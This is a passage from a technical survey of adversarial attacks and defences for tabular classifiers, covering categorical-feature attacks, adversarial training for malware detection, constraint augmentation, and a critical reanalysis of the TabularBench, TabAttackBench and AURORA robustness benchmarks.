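These results depend on the prices, which the group estimated from hypothetical scenarios. A defender needs only a lower limit for each price, because a model that resists an attack at one price also resists it at a higher price. The assumption of a fixed gain is harder to justify. When the group let fraudsters raise the transaction amount, every trained model still did better than the undefended one, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection. The group also treated the changeable features as independent, so the method is untested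 on dependencies like the instalment formula in LCLD.

### Categorical and binary features

The cost formula above also allows some odd rows. A change from (1, 0) to (1, 1) costs the same 10 dollars as half a switch, but it describes a customer who pays with two types of card at once. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) removes these rows by projecting twice in each step. One projection turns the inputs of each categorical feature into a proper mixture of categories, such as 60% "rents" and 40% "owns", and the other brings the total cost back within the budget. Tree ensembles can also use the embeddings (learned representations of categories) that this training produces.

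Training on mixtures still means training on rows that cannot exist. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, train on almost real categories instead. Their attack budget is the number of features the attacker may change. Trying every combination soon becomes too slow. With ten categories per feature and five features to change, each row has 100,000 combinations.

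Their attack searches for a probability distribution over altered rows. Each feature i has its own probabilities πᵢ, for example 70% "rents", 20% "mortgage" and 10% "owns". The attack maximises

(average loss on rows drawn from π) − w · max(0, S − ζ)

where S adds up −ln(probability of the original category) over all features, ζ is the allowance and w sets the strength of the penalty. S is a smooth stand-in for the number of changed features. In the example, the applicant rents, so housing adds −ln 0.7 = 0.36, close to the 30% chance of a change. The stand-in is less accurate for likely changes. If "rents" had a probability of only 1%, housing would add 4.6 for what is at most one change.

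Drawing a category at random has no slope, so PGD cannot improve the probabilities directly. The group uses a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the draw with

x′ᵢⱼ = exp((ln πᵢⱼ + gⱼ) / t) / (sum of the same expression over all categories)

where the gⱼ are random numbers and t is a small positive number. Suppose the random numbers for the three housing categories are 0.1, 1.9 and 0.3, and t = 0.1. The result is about (0.004, 0.996, 0.000), which is almost exactly "mortgage". Different random numbers would give a different category, but for any given set of them the result changes smoothly with π. The attack can therefore follow the gradient, averaged over several draws.

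Adversarial training minimises the network's loss on rows drawn from the worst distribution the attack can find. Xu and colleagues also adapt TRADES in this way, and report that their defence protects text models about as well as defences designed for language. But the attack draws each feature independently, so some draws would break any rules that link a table's features unless the defender added penalties or a repair step.

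#### "Free" adversarial training on binary features

Android malware detection is an extreme case of binary data. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) uses 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. It adapts "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced for images. The method is called free because it uses the same rows to update both the network and the attack, so the attack adds little computation.

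The binary version keeps a list of changes δ, in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1. At the start, all entries are 0. For each batch of apps, the trainer then repeats these steps m times:

1. Add δ to the apps, cut off any value below 0 or above 1, and update the network's weights on the result.
2. Compute how the loss would change with each input, and keep only the sign.
3. Select up to k features, either at random or by taking those with the largest gradients. Adding an unused permission leaves an app working, while removing a necessary one may break it, so the selection can exclude unsafe changes.
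4. Add the signs of the selected features to δ. If δ now changes more than k features, reset randomly chosen entries to 0 until it changes k.
5. Limit every entry of δ to the range from −1 to 1, so that later steps can still reverse it.

The trainer carries δ over to the next batch and divides the number of passes through the data by m, so the total number of weight updates stays the same.

The group trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on newer ones. The last three columns of the table give robust recall when the attacker may change 25, 50 or 100 features. SecSVM is a linear classifier that spreads its weights evenly over many features.

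| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, standard training | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Same network, adversarial training (m = 2, k = 75) | 1.1% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| SecSVM | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Weakly trained competition network (m = 2, k = 75) | 0.4% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
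| Strongly trained competition network (m = 10, k = 100) | 1.7% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled robust recall under 25 and 100 changes, but it also nearly tripled the false-positive rate, so some of the gain may come from flagging more apps. The competition networks showed a similar tradeoff. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the network with weak adversarial training did about as well as SecSVM and the network with standard training. The network with strong adversarial training did far better, but its false-positive rate exceeded the competition's 1% limit.

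DeepTrust won the competition's feature-attack track by running the two competition networks in sequence. If the strong network is not confident that an app is malware, the weak one examines it, and in some cases the decision then returns to the strong network. This brought the false-positive rate below 1% and raised robust recall at 100 changes to 19.9%. The attacker in these tests could query the system any number of times but had limited knowledge of its design. An attacker who knew the sequence could target both networks together, so 19.9% may overstate the system's robustness.

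In a separate test, an attacker with no knowledge of the model altered the app files themselves. DeepTrust caught 77.7% of the altered malware, compared with 78.3% before the attack, while the next-best system caught 35.8%. DeepTrust's networks had trained only on altered feature lists, which are easier to make than altered apps. Training on such examples therefore does not always fail on malware, although the Windows results might suggest that it does. But Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues did not test the individual networks on these files or train any on real altered apps, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from adversarial training.

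### Adding constraints as a defence

A defender can also make valid changes harder to find. Simonetto and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name constraint augmentation. It takes two features the attacker can change, compares each with its average in the training data and adds a new binary column:

new column = (feature 1 is at or above its average) XOR (feature 2 is at or above its average)

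XOR gives 1 when exactly one of the statements is true. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 dollars and the average applicant has 11 open accounts. The applicant from the earlier example, with 10,000 dollars and 6 accounts, is below both averages, so the new column is 0. If the attacker raises the number of accounts to 12, the column must change to 1, or the row is invalid. The group builds such columns only from the most important changeable features and trains the model on the enlarged table. XOR has no slope for a gradient attack to follow. The added columns did not noticeably reduce performance on clean data.

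The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the neural networks.

| Defence | CPGD on LCLD | MOEVA on LCLD | MOEVA on botnet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Retraining on MOEVA examples | 2.7% | 85.2% | 0.8% |
| Added constraints | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |

MOEVA's success rate on LCLD was 82.0% after retraining on a larger set of MOEVA examples, and 77.4% when that retraining was combined with added constraints. For random forests, added constraints cut MOEVA's success rate on LCLD from 41.5% to 19.7%, but on botnet data it rose slightly, from 5.4% to 6.6%.

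The attacker in these tests knew about the new columns and the rules behind them, so the defence does not depend on secrecy. But on LCLD, much of the effect may come from how the experiment measured distance. Changing a binary column from 0 to 1 is a move of length 1, and the attacker's budget was 0.2. If the distance included the new columns, the attacker could never flip one, and could move a feature across its average only if other features crossed theirs at the same time and left every new column unchanged. A real applicant does not face this limit, because the bank computes these columns itself and they change without any extra effort from the applicant.

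This explanation does not work for the botnet data, where the budget of 4 leaves room for several flips. There, the zero may mean that no valid adversarial examples remain, or only that MOEVA did not find them. An attacker targeting the defence could search over only the original columns and recompute the new ones after every change, which would automatically satisfy the added rules. The group tried only CPGD and MOEVA, so constraint augmentation has withstood attacks that account for the rules but has not been tested against one designed to get around them.

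## How TabularBench and other benchmarks measure robustness

The results in the previous section are hard to compare because they come from different datasets, budgets and attacks. A benchmark fixes the data, the attack and the scoring rule, so that only the model varies. TabularBench (Simonetto et al., NeurIPS 2024) does this for neural networks under domain constraints. The group released the data, the trained models and a public leaderboard. Users can load and score a model with one command.

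### The five datasets

Simonetto and colleagues looked for public datasets of real cases that had two classes and relations between features that they could write as rules. After an extensive review, they found five.

| Dataset | Critical class | Rows | Features | Constraints | Class balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | botnet connections | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| LCLD | loans that end in a charge-off | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 80 / 20 |
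| Malware | malicious Windows programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5 / 54.5 |
| URL | phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50 / 50 |
| WiDS | intensive-care patients who die | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 91.4 / 8.6 |

Some counts differ slightly within the paper. Its appendix gives LCLD ten constraints and WiDS 30.

The number of constraints does not reliably indicate difficulty. CTU has 360, but all are linear, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes, and an attacker can change 432 of the 756 features. In LCLD, seven of the ten constraints in the appendix are non-linear. The malware data has only seven constraints, but most of the 24,222 features appear in each one. Simonetto and colleagues consider URL the simplest case.

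Results on two of the datasets call for some caution. In WiDS, the attack tries to make a dying patient look like a survivor, which no one has an obvious reason to do, so the scores probably reflect sensitivity to bad data more than security. In CTU, the critical class is tiny. The published recall figures correspond to 407 botnet connections in the test set, so the difference between 95.1% and 95.3%, which appears often in the results, is a single connection.

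### One network through the benchmark

On LCLD, for example, Simonetto and colleagues train RLN, the network that learns how strongly to penalise individual weights, on about 915,000 loans and test it on another 305,000. About 61,000 of the test loans ended in a charge-off. They tune RLN for AUC, and it reaches 0.719, just below XGBoost's 0.723.

The evaluation then runs as follows:

1. Measure recall on unaltered charged-off loans. RLN catches 68.3%.
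2. Run CAA on the charged-off loans that RLN caught. The L2 budget is 0.5, CAPGD gets 10 iterations, and MOEVA gets 100 generations on the rows where CAPGD fails.
3. Check every altered loan against the domain constraints.
4. If an altered loan breaks a rule, put the original back and count it as correctly classified.
5. Report the share of charged-off loans that RLN still catches.

Under step 4, an invalid example counts as a failed attack. This is reasonable because a real lender would run similar checks. In the threat model of Simonetto and colleagues, a monitoring system quarantines any application that violates a constraint, so the attacker gains nothing from it. The software allows a small tolerance when it checks constraints because rounding errors can make a valid example appear to violate equations such as the instalment formula.

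For RLN, the type of attack makes all the difference:

| Test | Share of charged-off loans caught |
|---|---|
| No attack | 68.3% |
| Attack that ignores the constraints | 68.3% |
| Attack that respects the constraints | 0.0% |

RLN catches 683 of every 1,000 bad loans before the attack. CAA gets all 683 past it with valid applications. The attack that ignores the constraints gets none past it, but this isn't evidence that RLN is robust, because an altered loan with the wrong instalment counts as a failed attack even if it fools the network. Under the attack that ignores the constraints, all 70 networks that the group tested on LCLD scored within 0.1 percentage points of their clean recall.

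The scoring rule stops impossible rows from making a model look fragile, but it also gives the model full credit when the attack is bad at finding possible rows.

Simonetto and colleagues average each score over five random seeds. The clean scores all have a standard deviation of zero, so the seeds appear to vary the attack and not the training. The published spread, usually below one percentage point, shows how repeatable the attack is but not how much the score would change if someone retrained the same network.

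### Choosing the wrong defence

On LCLD, an attack that ignores the constraints is obviously useless because it changes no scores. On the phishing data, the same kind of attack produces plausible figures that suggest the wrong conclusion.

| Network on URL | Clean recall | Attack ignores constraints | Attack respects constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, standard training | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
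| TabTransformer, adversarial training | 93.9% | 57.8% | 56.7% |
| RLN, standard training | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| RLN, adversarial training | 95.2% | 56.6% | 56.2% |

Under the weaker attack (middle column), adversarial training appears to lower RLN's robustness by more than 33 percentage points. Under the stronger attack (last column), it raises robustness by 45 points. A company that tested only with the weaker attack would have rejected adversarial training and deployed the undefended network, which misses nine out of ten altered phishing addresses.

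Simonetto and colleagues do not explain why the two attacks agree so closely after adversarial training. Perhaps standard networks have many weak points outside the permitted region, which the attack finds first but which do not count as successes. Adversarial training may remove these, so that the remaining weak points are more often valid. But the two attacks also give similar scores for STG with standard training (59.6% and 58.0%), so nobody could tell in advance which networks need the constrained test.

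### What robust recall leaves out

The benchmark paper labels recall on the critical class as "accuracy", even before the attack, which can be very misleading. In the main results, TabNet with adversarial training has an "accuracy" of 98.4% on WiDS, but the appendix shows that it classifies only 10.4% of all patients correctly because it predicts death for nearly everyone.

The TabNet mentioned earlier, whose synthetic training rows came from a generator called GOGGLE, has a robust recall of 100% on LCLD because it rejects every applicant. Its clean accuracy is only 20.1%. Other models have the same problem. Of the 270 models in the detailed results, which cover the four datasets other than malware, 17 have a robust recall of 100%, and none of those 17 has an MCC above 0.01.

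Simonetto and colleagues leave these collapsed models out of the main figures and publish precision, accuracy and MCC in the appendix and on the leaderboard. But in the paper's screenshot of the leaderboard, from June 2024, the models are ranked by robust recall. The screenshot is filtered to show STG networks on CTU, and the top model was trained adversarially with synthetic rows from TVAE, another generator. It has a robust recall of 98.3% and a precision of about 1.3%.

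On a test set of about 55,000 connections, the top-ranked model catches 400 of the 407 botnet connections and raises about 31,000 false alarms. The STG network with standard training and no synthetic rows catches 388 and raises about seven false alarms. It ranks lower, at 95.3%, although no security team would prefer the top-ranked model.

These are extreme cases, and a reader who looks at MCC will spot them. A more common problem is that robust recall depends on how readily a model flags a row. Two STG networks trained adversarially on LCLD show this. One was trained with synthetic rows from the generator CTGAN, and the other with Cutmix, which mixes the features of real rows from the same class.

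| STG on LCLD, adversarial training | AUC | MCC | Good customers rejected | Robust recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with CTGAN rows | 0.700 | 0.21 | 58% | 81.2% |
| with Cutmix rows | 0.703 | 0.23 | 14% | 36.2% |

The two networks separate the two classes of loans about equally well, as measured by AUC and MCC. The 45-point gap in robust recall arises almost entirely because the first network flags far more loans. A lender could probably close most of the gap by changing the second network's threshold for flagging a loan, although nobody has tested how it would perform under attack at that threshold.

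Simonetto and colleagues report that, after adversarial training, a model's performance before an attack is correlated with its performance under attack. On LCLD, the correlation is 0.76, compared with 0.15 after standard training. But both performance measures are recall, and flagging more rows raises both, so some of the correlation may reflect how readily the models flag rows rather than how good they are.

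A simple fix would be to compute MCC under attack. In this threat model only members of the critical class attack, so only the counts of true positives and false negatives change. The last column below is calculated from the published figures; TabularBench does not report it.

| Model | Robust recall | MCC before attack | MCC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD: TabTransformer, standard training | 7.9% | 0.25 | −0.26 |
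| LCLD: TabTransformer, adversarial training | 70.3% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| LCLD: TabNet, adversarial training with GOGGLE rows | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| CTU: STG, standard training | 95.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CTU: STG, adversarial training with TVAE rows | 98.3% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The negative value means that, under attack, the undefended TabTransformer flags a smaller share of bad loans than of good ones. The useless TabNet drops below the defended TabTransformer, and the two STG networks swap ranks. A benchmark could also fix the false-positive rate for all models, as the Android competition did with its 1% limit.

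### Whether the attack is strong enough

Robust recall under CAA is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because a better attack might find valid examples that CAA missed. Simonetto and colleagues therefore vary the attack's settings: L2 budgets of 0.25, 1 and 5; between 5 and 100 gradient iterations; and between 50 and 1,000 search generations.

On the phishing data, the best networks that combine adversarial training with synthetic rows remain robust when the attack runs for longer, which suggests that the default settings do not stop CAA much too early. But running the same two searches for ten times as long would still miss any weakness that neither can find.

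The larger budgets are more informative. A distance of 5 is enough to move 25 inputs from one end of their range to the other, and the phishing data has only 63 features. An attacker with that much freedom should be able to make most phishing addresses look legitimate. One TabNet with adversarial training alone does fall to 0%, but the best TabNet with synthetic rows stays above 40%. Features that the attacker cannot change may protect it, or it may flag nearly everything the attack can reach as phishing. CAA may also get stuck, so a high score at this budget is as much a reason to doubt the attack as to trust the model.

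#### A newer attack on LCLD

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called CARDIFF, which alternates between altering a row to cause a wrong prediction and repairing the row. It first takes several PGD steps. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, then moves the altered row closer to the kind of row it was trained on. After each denoising step, CARDIFF also adjusts the row slightly to reduce its constraint violations. It repeats the whole cycle several times.

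Dogoulis and colleagues tested it on the LCLD data from TabularBench. They measured violation as the sum of squared errors over six relations between features, so zero means a row satisfies all six.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CAPGD fools the model most often but also has by far the largest average violation. If many of its rows are invalid, the TabularBench rule would discard them, and CARDIFF might then have the higher success rate. We can't tell from the table, because it gives the average violation and not the number of rows that pass every check. Some of CARDIFF's rows would fail too, since its average violation is above zero. CAPGD's large violation is odd for an attack with a repair step, and it may reflect how Dogoulis and colleagues ran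 the attack.

This comparison does not show that CAA is weak, because it covers only gradient attacks and omits MOEVA, the other half of CAA. On the same data, CAA already reduces RLN to 0%, the lowest possible score, using only valid rows. A new attack would matter most on defended networks, such as the TabTransformer with a robust recall of 70.3%, but CARDIFF's results do not cover them. CARDIFF also needs constraints that have a gradient, so if-then rules like those in the phishing data would first need a smooth approximation.

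#### The malware networks

All the networks in TabularBench look robust on the malware data, even without any defence.

| Network, standard training | Clean recall | Robust recall |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| RLN | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| STG | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| TabNet | 99.0% | 97.0% |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that these models are completely robust and exclude the dataset from their study of synthetic data. But an ineffective attack would produce the same results, and they do not rule this out.

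The attack may well be too weak to measure robustness here. Many of the features describe which libraries and system functions a program imports. If these features are binary, changing one moves the input a distance of 1, twice the allowed 0.5, so the attack could change only finer-grained features, such as the proportion of each byte value. MOEVA also has to search 24,222 features with only about 10,000 evaluations per program.

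Earlier experiments with AIMED strengthen this suspicion. AIMED changed many import features and got some working malware past a random forest, which shows that the features of working malware can change much more than the benchmark allows. The result does not transfer directly, because the model was different and AIMED had no 0.5 limit.

On the botnet data, TabTransformer and STG also keep all of their recall without a defence, but CAA reduces TabNet's to zero. This shows that the attack can succeed on this dataset under the same budget, which makes the other two results more believable. CAA has no such success on the malware data, so the scores there are little evidence of robustness until someone shows that it can break at least one network trained on that data.

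### Benchmarks that treat invalid rows differently

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often both call "realistic". A row is feasible if it obeys the rules of its domain, and plausible if it would look ordinary to an expert. An application for a 36-month loan that lists the wrong instalment is infeasible. An application from a student with an income of 400,000 dollars may break no rules but would seem unusual to a loan officer. TabularBench checks feasibility and uses the distance limit as a rough proxy for plausibility. Two later benchmarks handle these properties differently.

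#### TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang et al., 2025) compares attacks instead of defences. It runs five white-box attacks on four models and eleven datasets, three of which mix numerical and categorical features. Three of the attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD, limit how far each input can move. FGSM takes one step, BIM takes several smaller ones, and PGD does the same as BIM from a random starting point. The other two, DeepFool and C&W (Carlini and Wagner), look for the smallest change that flips the predicted class.

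The main score is the attack success rate, which He and colleagues define as the share of all test rows that the model gets wrong after the attack, including those it already got wrong. Logistic regression has an accuracy of 63.7% on their Higgs physics data, so its attack success rate is 36.3% before any row is changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if the attacker starts from correctly classified rows.

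Next to success, He and colleagues measure how visible the changes are in four ways:

- Proximity is the distance between the original and the altered row.
- Sparsity is the share of features that changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered rows that are statistical outliers. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how columns vary together, so raising a loan without its instalment counts as a larger change than raising both.
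- Sensitivity divides the change in each feature by that feature's standard deviation, so that a small move in a column that hardly varies counts for more.

In these results, the attacks that fool the models more often also produce more outliers. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, nearly all the rows from FGSM, BIM and PGD are outliers. C&W and DeepFool fool the models less often, and 14% to 34% of the rows from C&W and 20% to 46% of those from DeepFool are outliers. An evaluator who looked only at success rate would therefore pick the attacks whose output is easiest to detect.

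Deviation measures plausibility and cannot replace a check of the rules. A loan term of 37 months is close to normal values but still impossible. The scoring method of He and colleagues does not discard impossible rows, and their own figures show that it lets many through. For example, the eight categorical features in the Adult dataset are encoded as 99 inputs. A valid change can alter at most two inputs per feature, or 16 in total, but PGD alters about half of the 99.

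He et al. attribute this to PGD's projection step and describe it as an ability to handle categorical features. The random start is a simpler explanation. It moves every input up or down at random. Inputs at 0 cannot go lower, so about half of them change before the attack follows any gradient.

The PGD runs in TabAttackBench may also contain an error. With a limit of 0.3 on each of Adult's 105 inputs, the L2 distance cannot exceed 0.3 · √105, or about 3.07, but the reported average for PGD against one of the networks is 4.42. The PGD figures therefore need checking before anyone relies on them. The comparison between the other attacks is unaffected.

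TabAttackBench is useful for choosing an attack and measuring how conspicuous the attack's changes are, but it is of little use for choosing a defence because none of its four models was adversarially trained.

#### AURORA

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between these two. Its open-source tool, AURORA, keeps unrealistic rows in the score but gives them less weight.

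The tool first computes how far the altered rows lie from the originals, counting 2 for every switch of category, and adds a penalty for invalid categories once the distance is above a threshold T. The threshold is

T = 2 · (number of categorical features) + sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features

If x is the distance beyond the threshold, the weight is

- 1, if x is zero;
- 1 − 0.9x / T, if x is no larger than T;
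- T / (20 · (x − T/2)), if x is larger than T.

So the weight falls from 1 to 0.1 as the distance goes from T to 2T, and then approaches zero without reaching it.

Silva and colleagues tried this on one CatBoost model (boosted decision trees) that detects network intrusions from four features. They ran two versions of HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. The original version changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Its average distance was 147 and the threshold was 4.03, so its weight was about 0.0014 and its adjusted rate was 0.12%. The other version, which converted its results back into valid categories, changed 42.9% of the predictions and kept its full weight.

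AURORA rates a model's robustness from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more robust models. The score combines the weighted share of changed predictions, the weighted success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, and the relative loss of accuracy.

| Attacks used on the same model | Average over attacks | Strongest attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to tabular data | 65 | 13 |
| Original versions | 83 | 73 |

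Even the model's worst-case score falls in the tool's "robust" band under the original attacks, but the model is rated "not robust" under suitable ones. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could misjudge a model in this way. The same effect occurred in the RLN example, where an unsuitable attack left the score unchanged, except that AURORA reduces the credit for invalid rows gradually instead of removing it.

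The score is also not fully consistent, because the weights do not apply to the loss of accuracy. Impossible rows therefore still count in full for a third of the total. In the worst case with the original attacks, the two weighted figures are close to zero, and almost all of the drop from 100 to 73 comes from rows that Silva and colleagues regard as unrealistic.

The threshold of 4.03 is also loose enough that an attack can change both the protocol and the connection state of a network flow and still receive full weight, even though the result may describe a completely different kind of traffic. AURORA checks only whether each feature is valid by itself, since Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work. On credit data, it would give full weight to a 9,000-dollar loan whose instalment is still that of a 10,000-dollar loan.

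## How neural architectures compare and what robustness costs them

Simonetto and colleagues trained each of their five networks twice using only real rows, once with standard training and once with adversarial training. Comparing the two versions shows how robust each architecture is without adversarial training, and what adversarial training improves and worsens.

The benchmark paper reports robust recall separately from clean accuracy and MCC, so the table below combines them. In each cell, the first figure is for standard training and the second for adversarial training. The table omits the malware data, where the attack may be too weak.

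| Data | Network | Robust recall (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 94.0 → 93.1 | 0.880 → 0.862 |
| URL | RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 94.5 → 93.3 | 0.891 → 0.867 |
| URL | VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 92.8 → 92.5 | 0.856 → 0.850 |
| URL | STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 92.0 → 86.2 | 0.839 → 0.734 |
| URL | TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 94.6 → 70.0 | 0.892 → 0.495 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3 | 63.3 → 59.0 | 0.254 → 0.233 |
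| LCLD | RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 64.1 → 62.8 | 0.255 → 0.245 |
| LCLD | VIME | 2.4 → 10.4 | 64.5 → 65.1 | 0.251 → 0.250 |
| LCLD | STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 64.6 → 78.8 | 0.245 → 0.170 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0 | 65.6 → 79.9 | 0.262 → 0.000 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 45.9 → 65.1 | 81.0 → 79.4 | 0.383 → 0.373 |
| WiDS | RLN | 60.9 → 66.6 | 79.6 → 78.9 | 0.376 → 0.370 |
| WiDS | VIME | 50.3 → 52.1 | 82.3 → 81.7 | 0.384 → 0.376 |
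| WiDS | STG | 63.8 → 45.2 | 78.2 → 87.5 | 0.361 → 0.424 |
| WiDS | TabNet | 5.3 → 58.4 | 77.7 → 10.4 | 0.365 → 0.003 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| CTU | RLN | 94.1 → 97.1 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 0.894 → 0.937 |
| CTU | VIME | 40.8 → 94.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.974 → 0.974 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.967 → 0.971 |
| CTU | TabNet | 0.0 → 0.2 | 99.9 → 99.3 | 0.959 → 0.035 |

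Adversarial training seems to make TabTransformer, RLN and VIME much more robust with little loss in MCC, which never falls by more than 0.024. On LCLD, RLN goes from catching none of the altered bad loans to catching 63% of them, while its MCC falls by 0.010. The main exception is VIME on LCLD, which loses almost no MCC but gains little robustness.

These drops in performance probably apply only to light adversarial training. The training attack most likely used about a thirtieth of the test attack's budget, and nobody has published how much performance the same networks would lose if trained at the full budget.

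STG and TabNet behave very differently from the other three architectures, and clean accuracy is a poor measure of how they changed. On LCLD, clean accuracy rises by 14 percentage points for both, but STG loses almost a third of its MCC and TabNet loses all of it.

### Why similar clean scores hide different robustness

With standard training, the five networks perform almost equally well on clean LCLD data, with AUCs between 0.709 and 0.722 and MCCs between 0.245 and 0.262. Under attack, RLN detects none of the bad loans, while STG detects 53.6%.

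A clean test measures only how well a model scores rows that exist in the data. Suppose that risky borrowers tend to have both a poor grade from the lender and many open accounts. One model relies on the grade and another on the number of accounts. They will agree on most real applicants because the two features usually indicate the same level of risk, so a lender could not tell the models apart by their clean scores. But an applicant can close accounts and cannot change the grade, so only the second model is easy to fool.

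There is also weak evidence of a trade-off between MCC and robust recall across architectures. STG has the lowest MCC of the five on URL, LCLD and WiDS, but the highest robust recall on all three. The pattern does not extend to the other networks. On WiDS, TabNet has the second-lowest MCC and by far the lowest robust recall.

### Why STG resists attack without training

Simonetto and colleagues do not explain STG's head start. The obvious place to look is the gates. During training, STG multiplies each feature i by

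gᵢ = min(1, max(0, μᵢ + random noise))

where μᵢ is a learned number. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes many of them towards zero. At test time the network drops the noise and keeps the gates where training left them. If the gate on a feature is closed, an attacker gains nothing by changing that feature. If it is at 0.3, a change of 0.5 reaches the next layer as 0.15, although larger weights further on can undo this. The noise may help too, since a network that trains with randomly fluctuating inputs has reason not to depend heavily on any one of them.

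Sparsity alone cannot explain STG's robustness, because RLN also produces very sparse networks and TabNet also selects features, yet CAA reduces the accuracy of both to almost zero on LCLD. Robustness should depend on which features the network keeps. STG would be hard to attack if it keeps mostly features that the lender controls, while a sparse network that kept features the applicant controls would be easy to attack. Anyone could check this, because TabularBench publishes the trained networks and the flags that mark which features an attacker can change.

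Two findings count against the possibility that STG only looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. First, MOEVA, which uses no gradients, adds little on LCLD. Simonetto and colleagues report that CAPGD alone leaves STG with 55.5%, close to the 53.6% under the full attack, although the gap is wider on URL (72.6% against 58.0%). Second, Djilani and colleagues took rows that fooled one model and tried them on others. If poor gradients were protecting STG, rows made against another model should often beat a direct attack, but they never do.

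| Data | STG, no attack | STG, attacked directly | STG, given rows made against eight other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 66.0% | 52.6% | 59.8% to 65.1% |
| URL | 93.3% | 56.9% | 81.3% to 90.0% |
| WiDS | 77.6% | 63.6% | 70.1% to 77.6% |

Attacks also seem to transfer better from STG to RLN than from RLN to STG. On LCLD, the rows that fool RLN lower its recall by 68 percentage points but STG's by only 2.3. The direct attack on STG flips its prediction on just 13.4% of the bad loans, but the resulting rows lower RLN's recall by about 10 points. So a change large enough or well aimed enough to fool STG usually fools RLN too.

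All of this is based on one trained STG per dataset. An STG trained with a different penalty on open gates might keep different features and be far weaker.

### Does adversarial training always help?

Across the 25 pairs of models in Simonetto and colleagues' results, counting the malware data, adversarial training raises robust recall in 18, leaves it unchanged in two and lowers it in five. This contradicts their statement that it improves robustness in every case. Three of the five falls are for STG, although the one on botnet traffic is a difference of a single connection.

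The fall on WiDS is larger than it appears in the main text of the paper. The summary table there lists a robust recall of 50.3% for STG without adversarial training, but the detailed results list 63.8%. The lower figure is identical to VIME's in the next column, so it is probably a copying error. Djilani and colleagues attacked the same network again in 2025 and got 63.6%. With the corrected figure, adversarial training lowers STG's robust recall on WiDS by almost 19 points instead of five.

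On LCLD, STG's recall under attack falls even further after adversarial training, from 53.6% to 12.1%, but its clean recall also falls, from 66.4% to 15.6%. Of the bad loans it caught on clean data, STG still caught 81% under attack before training and 78% afterwards. Its recall under attack therefore fell mostly because it flagged far fewer loans, not because it became noticeably easier to fool.

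The next table therefore covers both kinds of mistake. It gives the share of good customers each network rejects and its MCC under attack, both calculated from the published figures as in the previous section.

| Network on LCLD | Good customers rejected | MCC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 38% → 45% | −0.26 → 0.20 |
| RLN | 37% → 39% | −0.32 → 0.20 |
| VIME | 36% → 35% | −0.30 → −0.22 |
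| STG | 36% → 6% | 0.15 → 0.10 |
| TabNet | 35% → 0% | −0.31 → 0.00 |

Measured this way, STG still gets worse, but by much less than its robust recall suggests. Some of the decline is real, because its AUC also falls, from 0.709 to 0.679, and moving the threshold cannot change AUC. TabTransformer and RLN score the same. STG without adversarial training does better than the adversarially trained versions of STG, VIME and TabNet, which is evidence against treating adversarial training as a safe default.

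TabTransformer's row also shows that, after adversarial training, the network turns away about 64 more of every 1,000 customers who would have repaid. Recall alone would suggest that the training only helped, since clean recall on bad loans rose from 69.5% to 73.9%.

On WiDS, the same calculation removes STG's apparent failure. Adversarial training raises its MCC under attack from 0.28 to 0.30, the same score as the adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN. STG's robust recall is about 20 points lower than theirs (45.2%, against 65.1% and 66.6%) only because adversarial training cut its false alarms by more than half.

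### A ranking on the phishing data

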